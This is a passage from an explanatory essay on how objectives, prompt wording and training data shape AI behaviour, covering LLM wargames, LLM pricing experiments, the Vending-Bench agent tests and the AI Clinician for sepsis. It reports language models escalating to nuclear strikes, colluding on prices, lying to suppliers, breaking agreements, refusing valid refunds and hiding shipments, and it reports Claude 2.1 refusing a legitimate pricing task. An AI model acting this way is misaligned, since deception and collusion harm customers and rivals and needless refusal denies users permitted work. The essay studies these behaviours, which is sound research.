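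New weapons alone did not cause escalation, but the models launched nuclear strikes after they were given a new goal. League and Dawson therefore propose that escalation is "a function of game objectives, not model disposition". Comparing the second set-up with the third is close to a controlled test of the objective's effect, provided that nothing else changed between them.

They had only a few runs of each set-up, and they say these can't distinguish their explanation from the others. For example, suppose the last two set-ups had three runs each, with nuclear use in none of the first set-up's runs and all of the second's. If the goal made no difference and three of the six runs were going to involve nuclear use anyway, this pattern would still occur by chance one time in 20.

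A second problem with the comparison is that League and Dawson let players describe their moves freely, while the models in Payne's tournament chose from a list. That list had nine nuclear steps between 125 and 950 and one more at 1000, so Payne's models saw on every turn that nuclear moves were available, whereas League and Dawson's players had to think of them first. Either the missing list or the missing goal could explain why League and Dawson's first two set-ups stayed peaceful.

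The third set-up also changed two things about the goal at once. The game now supplied the goal, whereas Red had previously chosen its own aims, and the supplied goal favoured Red's victory. If the game had instead told Red to settle the dispute without a war, escalation might have been less likely. Separating the effect of being given a goal from the effect of its content requires testing several versions of the goal, as in experiments on how a goal's wording changes the prices that language models set.

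### The same crisis with different players

The strongest evidence against a purely goal-based explanation comes from Payne's alliance scenario. Its prompt warned that three allies were watching and that any sign of weakness would cost the player their support. The scenario, the list of steps and the scoring rule stayed the same, but the results depended on which models were playing:

| Players | Highest step | Length of game |
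|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini | 850 | 16 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude | 575 | 19 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and itself | 125 | 40 turns |

In its game against itself, GPT-5.2 never went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, though one side slowly lost territory throughout. Its stated aim was to preserve the alliance's credibility while "keeping nuclear thresholds distant". GPT-5.2 never went above 250 against Claude, so Claude must have been the player that reached 575.

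The goal set by the game can't fully explain escalation. If it did, these three games should have looked much more alike. They may have differed because Payne's prompt described what was at stake without telling the players what to achieve, so each model could choose its own goal. But Claude and Gemini reached a strategic nuclear threat without an explicit goal, which League and Dawson's players did not do in their first two set-ups. The list of moves or the scoring rule might account for that difference.

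In the games with deadlines, models also behaved differently in the same scenario. In the first strike scenario, Gemini chose strategic nuclear war on turn 4 of a game against GPT-5.2. In a game against Gemini, Claude opened by returning its forces to their starting positions. It wrote that its intelligence reports were only moderately reliable and that acting on a false warning could start the war it was trying to prevent. Claude later escalated and won.

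The end of a game didn't affect every model in the same way. In a power transition game without a scenario deadline, Claude was losing to GPT-5.2 on turn 40, the last possible turn. It signalled a nuclear deployment (175) but made a strategic threat (850), and won. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the alliance scenario, the losing side also reached turn 40 but made no such move. The scenarios differed, and that side was only 0.48 points behind, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

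A single game per pairing is also weak evidence, because each model responds to the other and one early aggressive move can change the rest of the game. When a restrained model plays a copy of itself, it faces little aggression to respond to. Payne's results show that the same model can escalate in one setting and hold back in another, and that models can behave differently in the same setting. A goal may therefore make escalation more likely without affecting every model equally.

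### Separating the goal from the list of moves

League and Dawson propose an experiment with one version of one model and one scenario. It would vary whether the players choose their own goals or receive them from the game, and whether they write their own moves or choose from a list, giving four versions of the game. They estimate that it would need a few hundred runs.

With 100 runs of each version, a difference between nuclear use in 30% and 50% of games would be hard to attribute to chance. Keeping the same version of the model matters because a company's update during the experiment could change the behaviour too. The possible results would point to different sources of escalation:

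| Where nuclear use is common | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| When the game sets the goal, with or without a list | The goal |
| When players choose from a list, whoever sets the goal | The list of moves |
| Only when the game sets the goal and provides a list | The two features together |
| In all four versions | The model, its training text or another feature that all four versions share |
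| In none of them | A feature of Payne's games that this experiment leaves out, or a difference between the models |

If the goal or the list explains the behavior, earlier studies measured the design of their games more than the models' character. Their results would still matter to anyone planning to use a language model in a similar setting, because a military planner who asks a model how to win a dispute is also giving it a goal.

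The last row is possible because Payne's games differed from League and Dawson's in other ways. His scoring rule gave territory to the player on the higher step, and many of his scenarios had deadlines. It would be useful to rerun his alliance scenario with the scoring rule reversed or removed, after telling the players about the change. If Claude still made strategic nuclear threats when the threats no longer gained territory, the rule could not be the reason.

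An experiment with one model can't distinguish Payne's explanation from Panda and Reddie's. If nuclear use is common in all four versions, the cause could be the model's pretraining text or the RLHF that followed. Comparing the model before and after RLHF would help separate these causes. If it escalated much more before RLHF, that would support Payne's account of restraint. To test Panda and Reddie's explanation, researchers could further train one copy of a model on accounts of de-escalation and negotiated endings, train another copy on the same amount of unrelated text, and run both through the same crisis.

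## Language models as sellers: how the wording of the goal changes prices

League and Dawson changed both who set the goal and what it was, so their crisis games could not separate the effects of the two. Pricing experiments allow a cleaner comparison because researchers can keep the market and the language model the same, change a sentence or two of the prompt, and compare the resulting prices.

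In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of language models set prices for two competing firms that sold similar products, with one model per firm. In each of 300 periods, both models chose a price, then received both prices and their own firm's sales and profit. They could not send each other messages, and their prompts did not disclose that the rival was a computer program. Because a language model keeps no memory between calls, each model wrote plans and insights that were included in its next prompt, along with the results of the last 100 periods.

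### The market and its two benchmarks

Each unit costs 1 to make. A firm's sales depend on both prices:

sales = 100 × a / (a + b + 1)

Here a = exp((2 − own price)/0.25), and b is the same expression with the rival's price. The 1 stands for customers who buy from neither firm. Profit is sales × (price − 1). The models were not given this formula and had to learn from their results.

Fish and colleagues compared the models' prices with two benchmarks. The competitive price, 1.47, is the equilibrium when the firms compete for a single period. The monopoly price, 1.92, is what a single owner of both firms would charge to maximise their total profit. The last row of this table, calculated from the formula, shows the temptation to undercut a rival who charges the monopoly price:

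| Own price | Rival's price | Own profit per period | Rival's profit per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| 1.92 | 1.92 | 33.8 | 33.8 |
| 1.66 | 1.92 | 41.0 | 20.2 |

A firm that cuts its price from 1.92 to 1.66 gains 7.2 in that period. But if the rival responds by charging 1.47 from then on, the firm loses at least 11.5 in every later period. A seller who expects that response and wants the highest profit over 300 periods should keep its price high.

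### Two ways to ask for profit

Both prompts told the model to make maximising the user's long-run profit its top priority and to explore many pricing strategies. The cautious prompt added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The bold prompt suggested "possibly risky or aggressive options" for gathering data and noted that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. It also told the model to settle on a strategy only once it was confident that no other would earn more.

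Neither prompt instructs the model to collude, cooperate with its rival, punish price cuts or avoid a price war. Fish and colleagues use "algorithmic collusion" broadly to mean prices above the competitive level that no human designed the algorithm to produce. As the table shows, the goal of long-run profit alone can justify such prices if each seller expects the other to retaliate.

The researchers ran each prompt 21 times with GPT-4 and measured prices over the last 50 periods. With the bold prompt, the average price was 1.69, about halfway between the two benchmarks, and the average profit was 28.6. With the cautious prompt, prices were substantially higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly level. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the cautious version with GPT-5.2, and prices were still high, averaging 1.79. They did not report results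 for the bold prompt with that model, so the rerun does not show whether the wording still affects prices.

Fish and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same objective in both prompts, long-run profit, and varied the advice about how to pursue it. A program that scored each price by its expected long-run profit would have ignored the extra sentences, but they changed both GPT-4's prices and its written plans. In those plans, GPT-4 focused more on keeping prices within a profitable range under the cautious prompt and more on undercutting under the bold one.

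Fish and colleagues asked models with the cautious prompt whether a lower price than the competitor's would typically sell more, and the models answered yes in all 20 trials. This suggests that the bold prompt did not change prices simply by teaching the models about demand.

The better prompt for a firm may depend on its rival's prompt. Two cautious sellers earned more than two bold ones, but when a cautious seller faced a bold one, the bold seller charged less and earned more.

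Wording had a similar effect in auctions where two models repeatedly bid for an item worth the same to both, and the winner paid its own bid. When the prompt reminded the models that winning with a lower bid means a higher profit, their average profit was 11.5% of the item's value. When it instead reminded them that higher bids win more often, they bid almost the full value and earned 0.6%.

### Plans to avoid a price war

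The models' plans suggest that prices stayed high partly because the models were avoiding price wars. Fish and colleagues found 239 sentences about price wars in the plans, and a program that compares the meaning of sentences classed 221 as closer to avoiding a price war than to starting one. About 60% of these came from the cautious prompt. However, sentences about price wars are rare in a set of more than 88,000, and a model's written reasons may not drive its choice.

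To test whether the plans affected prices, the researchers returned to early points in finished runs and replaced the model's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. They also erased the model's insights, in case these contradicted the new plan. Across 3,024 reruns, the next price rose by an average of 0.039. When they inserted a plan to undercut the competitor instead, the next price fell by 0.038. They erased the insights in both cases, so that step alone can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

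These effects are small compared with the gap of 0.45 between the competitive and monopoly prices, so fear of a price war probably explains only part of the high prices. However, inserting a single sentence may understate the effect of a fear that runs through a model's reasoning. The cautious prompt seems to have produced some of this fear already, since the inserted sentence raised prices by only 0.020 under that prompt, compared with 0.058 under the bold one.

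The models retaliated, but mildly. Under the cautious prompt, a price cut of 0.10 by one seller was followed by a cut of about 0.01 by the other in the next period. Under the bold prompt, the other seller's cut was about 0.002. Both responses are far weaker than the permanent price war in the example above, so cautious sellers may have given up profit by overestimating the danger of undercutting.

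### Changing the instruction or the profits

Fish and colleagues also tried to make the bold sellers less patient. They changed the goal to earning profit over many periods but always preferring earlier profit, which resembles a lower discount factor. The average price hardly changed, from 1.689 to 1.685. The models' plans became 1.8 times as likely to express concern about price wars, perhaps because the new sentence drew attention to the future.

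This result could mean either that the models ignored the new goal or that the goal did not change the best price. Given the profits in the table, if undercutting triggers a permanent price war, a seller should keep charging the monopoly price unless its discount factor is below about 0.39. At 0.39, profit two periods away counts for only 15% of its value. The prompt did not say how strongly to prefer early profit, and a mild preference would give little reason to cut prices.

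Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and the cautious prompt again led to higher prices. He then tried three ways to lower them: a warning in the prompt that somebody was monitoring the market, a penalty subtracted from the profits of firms that kept their prices above the competitive level, and an extra seller that charged random prices centred on 1.47. With the penalty, the models saw only their reduced profits, not the rule behind them. Average prices over seven runs of each version were:

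| | Cautious prompt | Bold prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.73 | 1.40 |
| Warning in the prompt | 1.58 | 1.45 |
| Penalty on profits | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| Extra seller | 1.33 | 1.29 |

Under the cautious prompt, the penalty brought the average price down to 1.51, close to the competitive price of 1.47. The models still had the goal of maximising profit, but high prices now earned less. The penalty seems to have worked better than the warning, which gave an average of 1.58, although with only seven runs the difference could be due to chance. Adding a third seller had the largest effect, pushing prices below 1.38, the competitive price with three sellers. Part of this effect is ordinary competition, because the third seller takes customers from the other two.

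The bold prompt led to prices above the competitive level with GPT-4 but below it with DeepSeek-V3.1, so the effect of a prompt depends on the model.

### A goal in a prompt and a reward in training

A training reward changes a network's parameters, as it did for the Pong agents, but a goal in a prompt does not. If a language model sets a bad price, the low profit appears as a number in its next prompt. How the model responds depends on its earlier training, including what it has learned about words such as "profit" and "aggressive".

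That training had other aims, which Fish and colleagues describe as predicting text and then giving people satisfying answers. Either stage could leave the model with habits that affect its prices. Fish and colleagues could not determine why the models were wary of price wars, because researchers can't yet reliably trace a model's output to particular training documents.

Training can override a stated goal, as a trial with no rival seller shows. Fish and colleagues told five models to maximise long-run profit, without the cautious or bold additions. Claude 2.1 refused to set a price in two of its three runs, and in one refusal it objected that its advice could help to take advantage of consumers. GPT-3.5 accepted the task but never settled near the most profitable price, probably because it lacked the skill to find it. GPT-4 settled near that price in all three runs. A failure to maximise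 profit is therefore not enough to show whether a model lacked skill or put another concern ahead of profit, as Claude 2.1 did.

### A year with a vending machine

*Vending-Bench 2*, from the AI evaluation company Andon Labs, tests how language models pursue profit when they have many more ways to earn it. Each model gets $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco. For one simulated year, the model finds suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and answers complaints.

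The prompt tells the model that its primary goal is "to maximize profits and your bank account balance" over the year, and that only the final balance will count. Users discussing the benchmark online have also quoted an instruction to "do whatever it takes", which a model could read as permission to lie. A real owner would probably want the business to be honest as well as profitable, but the score counts only money. Paying a refund therefore lowers the score, and there is no penalty for leaving a customer angry at the end of the year.

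In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another. In a July 2026 test described by Inc. Russia, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks that cost $1.50 for less than $2.15. Once its rivals agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Water sales at the machine run by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 fell to zero overnight, and Opus matched the price the next day. Although GPT-5.6 Sol had broken the agreement first, it then complained to the simulated management and demanded a penalty for Opus.

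In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported on three newer models. It counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. The table compares these models with the two from July. The balances come from games that each model played alone:

| Model | Average final balance | Lies to suppliers | Price agreements with rivals | Other conduct |
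|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | yes | in all six Arena games | ignored valid refund requests |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | yes | none | refused refunds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | none seen | proposed one, then broke it | complained about a rival |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | yes | none | kept goods it had not paid for |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | yes | none | hid duplicate shipments and refused most refunds |

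Some of these lies saved money. Opus 5.5 was paying one supplier $1.35 per soda but told a second supplier that it paid $1.00, and the second supplier matched the false price.

A model can earn a high balance without lying, however. GPT-6 Astra earned the most, an average of $15,515, and Andon Labs reports that it never lied. Honesty did not guarantee a high balance either. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no deception by Claude Opus 4.8, which earned less than its predecessor. *AutoVend* (2026) points out that we can learn little from final results alone about why a model succeeded or failed. A high balance could come from good stock choices, hard bargaining or lies.

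Models with the same goal also treated their rivals differently. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start price collusion when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about 30 times and rejected it each time, whereas Opus 5 had proposed or joined price agreements in every game. The difference between the two Opus models may come from training, but they also faced different rivals. A refusal to collude also doesn't prove that a model values fairness over profit, because a model that seeks only profit may also refuse an agreement if the others are likely to break it.

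According to Inc. Russia, the researchers acknowledged that the models knew they were in a simulation and that the tests were too limited to rank the models' trustworthiness with confidence. A model might lie to a simulated supplier the way an honest person bluffs at poker. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, replied that people usually know the difference between a game and real life, but that nobody has shown that current models do.

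These comparisons keep the goal the same and change the model, whereas the experiment with the cautious and bold prompts kept the model and changed the goal. They show that the goal alone doesn't determine a model's conduct, but not how much the goal contributes to the lying. To find out, Andon Labs could rerun GPT-6 Sol with a sentence added telling it to earn as much as it could without deceiving anyone. If the lies stopped, the original wording would be part of the explanation, but if they continued, the model's training would be a more likely cause.

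## The AI Clinician: treatment advice for sepsis

Andon Labs could rerun its vending machine with a new instruction, but nobody can rerun a patient's treatment. A program that learns to recommend treatments usually has only hospital records to learn from, so any strange advice may come from its objective or from gaps in those records.

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Blood pressure often falls, and doctors can raise it with intravenous fluid or with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Excess fluid builds up in the tissues and can damage organs, and vasopressors can harm the heart and circulation. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, doctors have traditionally aimed for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, giving fluid first and adding vasopressors if that wasn't enough. They still disagree about the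 right target and how to balance the two treatments.

### From hospital records to doses

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, built a system that recommends a dose of each treatment every four hours. They trained it on records from a dataset of 17,083 intensive care admissions for sepsis at a Boston teaching hospital. For each admission, they summarised up to 72 hours of data in four-hour steps, using 48 variables that included age, blood pressure and laboratory results.

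A clustering program then sorted these summaries into 750 groups of similar cases, called states. Two further states stood for discharge and death. The researchers divided each treatment into five levels, which gives 25 possible combinations:

| Level | Fluid over four hours (ml) | Vasopressor (micrograms per kg of body weight per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none |
| 2 | up to 50 | up to 0.08 |
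| 3 | 50–180 | 0.08–0.22 |
| 4 | 180–530 | 0.22–0.45 |
| 5 | over 530 | over 0.45 |

The reward came only at the end of a patient's record. It was 100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if not. The discount factor was 0.99, so a late death counted almost as much as an early one.

To predict the effect of a dose, the researchers counted what had happened to earlier patients. If 40 patients in one state received a certain dose and 10 of them moved to a certain new state, the probability of that move in the model was 25%. The researchers dropped moves that occurred fewer than five times.

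They then computed the policy using policy iteration, which starts with a random dose for each state. It calculates the expected reward from every state, switches each state to the dose with the highest expected reward, and repeats these two steps until no switch brings an improvement.

The researchers built 500 versions with different groupings of patients. To be cautious, they compared the versions by the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for their value, and chose the one with the highest. They tested that version on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American intensive care units. Those records didn't include 90-day survival, so the researchers used deaths in hospital instead.

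On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. In the second set of hospitals, doctors gave patients vasopressors 17% of the time, while the AI Clinician recommended them 30% of the time. Komorowski and colleagues estimated the value of its policy at 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' policy. They also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

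### A reward only at the end

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) objected in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the reward ignores short-term goals such as a healthy blood pressure. They built their own version of the system, and it recommended no treatment for one patient even though the patient's blood pressure was below 65 mmHg for many hours.

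In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model, with one-hour steps and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. The example was also unusual, because the patient's doctors had tolerated a blood pressure of 50 mmHg for more than 10 hours with little or no increase in vasopressors.

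In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues also defended their choice of 90-day survival as the objective, because it is what matters to patients. They noted that randomised trials had found no difference in deaths between blood pressure targets, and that treatments that improve short-term measurements sometimes worsen survival. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) warn in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* that a system rewarded only for blood pressure might give harmful amounts of vasopressor.

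If untreated low blood pressure kills patients, a policy that ignores it will earn less reward for survival, and a program with enough data should learn to treat it. With limited data, the program may not be able to identify which of a dozen or more decisions led to a death. The StarCraft agents that were rewarded only for winning had a similar problem. Jeter and colleagues' example could reflect an objective that tolerates low pressure when it is harmless, or a program that failed to learn when low pressure is dangerous.

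### Why a program might undertreat the sickest patients

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, including three of the AI Clinician's developers, trained similar programs on sepsis records from the same Boston hospital (*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, 2018). The programs tended to recommend very little treatment for the sickest patients, which made no medical sense.

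Nearly all of the very sick patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died anyway. Because so few went untreated, the data didn't show that withholding treatment would be worse. The objective was still survival, but the program had no reliable way to estimate how many patients would survive without treatment.

Komorowski and colleagues limited this problem by leaving out rare treatment choices, but five cases are still very few. Suppose ten rarely used doses each carry a 20% risk of death, and five patients received each one. The chance that all five patients survive on a given dose is 33%, so there is a 98% chance that at least one of the ten doses has no deaths. A program that picks the dose with the best record will usually pick one that did well by chance.

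In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues reported that doctors had chosen the recommended dose more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. That threshold is only slightly above the 4% expected if doctors chose at random among the 25 doses. In the other 237 states, nearly a third, doctors chose the recommended dose 5% of the time or less.

Hidden differences between patients can also make a useful drug look harmful. In this invented example, one state contains 100 severe and 100 mild cases that the program can't tell apart. A vasopressor lowers the risk of death in both groups, but doctors can see who is sicker and treat mostly the severe cases:

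| | Severe cases | Mild cases | Deaths overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 90 patients, 50% die | 10 patients, 8% die | 46% |
| Untreated | 10 patients, 60% die | 90 patients, 10% die | 15% |

A program given only the last column would withhold the drug. Even millions of such records would not change this, because they would not show which patients were sicker.

Some of this information never reaches the records. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* gives the example of insensible fluid loss, which hospitals can't record electronically. A program might recommend more fluid to replace it, while a doctor at the bedside can see that the patient already has too much.

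Researchers lose other information in the records when they group the patients. Gottesman and colleagues sorted the same patients into 100 groups five times, changing only the random starting point of the clustering program. The four later policies matched the first on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 groups, agreement fell to 14%. The reward was the same every time, so most of the advice depended on how the program grouped the patients.

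The four-hour steps also hide information. Jeter and colleagues point out that within a single step, a patient's blood pressure can fall sharply and then recover after a dose of vasopressor. The summary of that step may show a normal pressure and the dose, and a program could learn to give the drug to patients who don't need it.

### Estimating survival from other doctors' decisions

The AI Clinician had not treated anyone, so Komorowski and colleagues had to estimate how its patients would have fared. They used weighted importance sampling, which averages the outcomes of past patients but gives more weight to those whose doctors happened to follow the new policy. A patient's weight is the product, over all time steps, of:

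(chance that the new policy gives the dose) / (chance that doctors gave the dose)

If the new policy always gives one particular dose in each state, a patient's weight falls to zero if the doctor departs from it even once. Even if doctors chose the recommended dose half the time, over 13 steps only one patient in 8,192 would receive it every time. Komorowski and colleagues therefore assumed the AI Clinician would give its recommended dose 99% of the time and some other dose 1% of the time. This keeps every patient in the calculation, but if the 1% is split evenly among the other 24 doses, one disagreement still makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller.

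Gottesman and colleagues counted how many patients are left without this adjustment. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of 25 had received exactly the treatment that the team's learned policy recommended. These patients stayed for an average of 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients. A policy that always chose the doctors' most common dose matched the treatment of only 167 patients.

Patients with short stays and little treatment tend to be healthier, so the method can favour bad policies. In most of the 500 versions of the AI Clinician, a policy of never giving either treatment scored higher than the doctors did. Komorowski and colleagues explained that this estimate used only patients who had needed no drugs. They said this could not explain the AI Clinician's own score, because it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. That is a fair answer to the claim that the AI Clinician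 scored well by withholding treatment, but its score could still depend on a small and untypical group of patients.

The score itself is suspiciously high. Gottesman and colleagues give a rough formula that converts a policy's value into a death rate:

value ≈ γᵀ × (100 − 200 × death rate)

Here T is the number of steps in a typical record, about 14 in the Boston data. With γ at 0.99, the doctors' value of 56.9 implies that about 17% of patients die, close to the 16.4% who died in the second set of hospitals. The AI Clinician's value of 84.5 implies a death rate below 2%. Changing the doses of two treatments would have to prevent about nine in ten deaths, which is very hard to believe.

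Researchers can check such an estimate in a simulation, where they can apply the new policy and see what happens. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment by Oberst and Sontag, who simulated sepsis patients and hid their glucose levels and diabetes status from the learning program. Estimates from the simulated records were too optimistic, and the policy performed poorly on new simulated patients.

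Komorowski and colleagues also reported low mortality among patients whose doses matched the advice, but this evidence has a similar weakness. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so any policy that mostly recommends small doses will seem to match the doses that survivors received.

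### Training on different rewards

The AI Clinician's advice alone isn't enough to judge its reward, because the data also affect that advice. Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, trained a neural network on sepsis records and changed one part of the set-up at a time. Their baseline reward came every hour and measured the change in a patient's predicted odds of dying within 30 days. The alternative came at the end of the stay and combined survival over the following year with a score for organ failure at that point.

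The long-term reward led to larger doses of fluid, but so did changes that had nothing to do with the objective:

| Version | Share of steps with the highest fluid dose |
|---|---|
| Doctors' practice | 10% |
| Baseline with hourly reward | 13% |
| Baseline with other random starting points | 6–14% |
| Four-hour steps instead of one-hour steps | 32% |
| No information about earlier treatment | 38% |
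| Long-term reward, with most weight on survival time | 40% |

The long-term reward raised the share well beyond the range that random starting points produced in the baseline. However, policies trained on long-term rewards varied more from one starting point to another. Lu and colleagues chose the best of five runs in each case, but had to use a different selection method for the long-term rewards.

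The printed formula for the long-term reward also has a flaw. In the last row's version, the reward is 0.41 for a patient who dies after six months but at most 0.22 for one who survives the year. This may be a misprint, since Lu and colleagues intended longer survival to count for more. If the program used the formula as printed, the policy in the last row was not trained to keep patients alive. Versions that gave more weight to the organ failure score, where the flaw shrinks or disappears, also recommended high doses of fluid more often than the baseline did.

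Festor, Jia and several of the AI Clinician's developers changed the reward to make its advice safer. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defined four kinds of unsafe decision:

- giving no vasopressor and little or no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure
- giving the maximum vasopressor dose to a patient with high blood pressure
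- giving no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins
- giving the maximum fluid dose to a patient who has normal blood pressure and already holds too much fluid

They subtracted 30 points from the reward for each such decision in the training records and trained the system again. They arrived at 30 by trial and error, as the amount needed to change the policy. Across 984,269 decision points, the number of unsafe decisions was:

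| | Unsafe decisions | Share of all decisions | Change from doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 21,489 | 2.2% | |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.0% | −7% |
| Retrained with penalties | 18,929 | 1.9% | −12% |

The retrained system recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, perhaps to treat low blood pressure that the original had left untreated. The new reward probably contributed to this change, but the comparison isn't fully controlled because the learning algorithm also changed. The original used policy iteration, while Festor and colleagues retrained the system with Q-learning, which learns directly from patients' records.

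The penalties reduced the original system's unsafe advice by only about 6%, although they targeted those decisions. One possible reason is that the policy groups patients into states and must recommend the same dose for everyone in a state. If 5% of the patients in a state have dangerously low blood pressure, a 30-point penalty for leaving them untreated lowers the average reward for withholding treatment by only 1.5 points, so withholding it may still earn the highest reward. If so, describing patients in more detail might help more than a larger penalty.

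Not every "unsafe" decision by a doctor was a mistake. Festor and colleagues note that some patients with bleeding around the brain need unusually high blood pressure, and that the records probably included some dying patients whose doctors had stopped aggressive treatment.

### Sorting the surprising advice by cause

These experiments make it possible to separate some of the causes, although the evidence comes from several related systems:

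| Surprising advice | Most likely cause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Little treatment for the sickest patients | Thin data and hidden differences | It occurs with both final and hourly rewards |
| Vasopressors for everyone at every step | Coarse description of patients | It occurs when the program has no record of earlier treatment |
| Vasopressors for patients with normal blood pressure | Four-hour steps | A summary can hide a fall and recovery, though nobody has tested this directly |
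| Low blood pressure left untreated | Partly the objective | Penalties for it seem to have changed the advice |
| More vasopressor than doctors give | Unclear | It occurs with both final and hourly rewards |

Undertreatment of the sickest patients is the easiest behavior to separate from the objective, because it appeared under two different reward schedules. Gottesman and colleagues found it in programs rewarded only at the end, which seems to support Jeter and colleagues' criticism, but Lu and colleagues also found it in their baseline system, which was rewarded every hour. That system rarely recommended maximum doses of both treatments for the sickest patients, though doctors often gave them. It was also at least five times as likely as doctors to recommend vasopressors for the mildest cases.

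The general preference for vasopressors is harder to explain. The AI Clinician's developers suggest that giving them early avoids excess fluid, whose harm appears later. A reward for 90-day survival would favour this. But Lu and colleagues' baseline system, which had no reward for long-term survival, recommended vasopressors at 60% of steps, compared with 16% for doctors. The preference could come from something the records have in common, or it could be good medical advice.

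Another cause is the list of treatments available to the program. When Gottesman and colleagues let a program decide only whether to put patients on a ventilator, it chose ventilation much more often than doctors did. The program had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, but ventilation was the only treatment it could choose. The overuse disappeared after the researchers added fluid and vasopressors to its options.

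### When to start vasopressin

Doctors usually treat septic shock, in which fluid alone can't maintain blood pressure, with the vasopressor norepinephrine, and may then add a second one, vasopressin. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, published in the medical journal JAMA, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to address the narrower question of when to add vasopressin. Their study, known as OVISS, covered 14,453 patients in 232 hospitals. According to ESICM's *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025), they trained the model on 3,608 of these patients and tested it on the rest.

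ICU Management & Practice (2025) reports that the researchers trained the model to maximise both survival and haemodynamic stability, meaning steady blood pressure and circulation. This objective differed from the AI Clinician's and included a short-term goal of the kind that Jeter and colleagues thought the AI Clinician lacked.

The model still recommended more vasopressin than doctors gave. Lesnick, in a summary for the website JournalFeed, gives the main figures:

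| | Model | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who should receive or did receive vasopressin | 87% | 31% |
| Median start after shock began | 4 hours | 5 hours |
| Norepinephrine dose at the start (micrograms per kg per minute) | 0.20 | 0.37 |

When doctors' decisions agreed with the model, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower, after adjustment for recorded differences between patients. If 30% of patients would otherwise have died, that corresponds to a death rate of about 26%. This benefit is far more believable than the one implied by the AI Clinician's score. Doctors and a model also have fewer ways to disagree when deciding when to start one drug than when choosing among 25 doses every four hours.

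But the comparison comes from past records. Doctors who wait until the norepinephrine dose is high are giving vasopressin to patients in deeper shock, and the adjustment can't remove differences that nobody recorded. The Bottom Line's *OVISS* notes that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin did not find a significant reduction in deaths. Those trials are a reason to doubt that earlier vasopressin alone explains the difference, though they don't refute the model's rule, because they didn't test it. SCCM's *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* argues that the severity of the shock matters more than starting the drug by a fixed time.

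In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, critical care doctor Natalie Achamallah cautions that OVISS does not show that the model makes better decisions than clinicians. The researchers plan to use the model in clinical settings, according to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*. A May 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, found that most evidence for AI in sepsis care was still retrospective. The review supported systems that advise doctors but called for stronger evidence before any system treats patients unsupervised.

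Researchers have also studied how doctors respond to such advice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023) used 24 patient scenarios with dose suggestions from the AI Clinician, and *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) examined whether clinicians accept treatment recommendations based on the same system. Such studies can show whether advice changes prescriptions, but not whether the changes save lives. A randomised trial could test that by giving the model's advice to the doctors of half the patients and comparing deaths in the two groups. To find out whether the reward for stable circulation leads the model to recommend vasopressin so often, researchers would have to retrain it on the same records with a reward for survival alone.

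## Selecting patients and setting school hours: two public services

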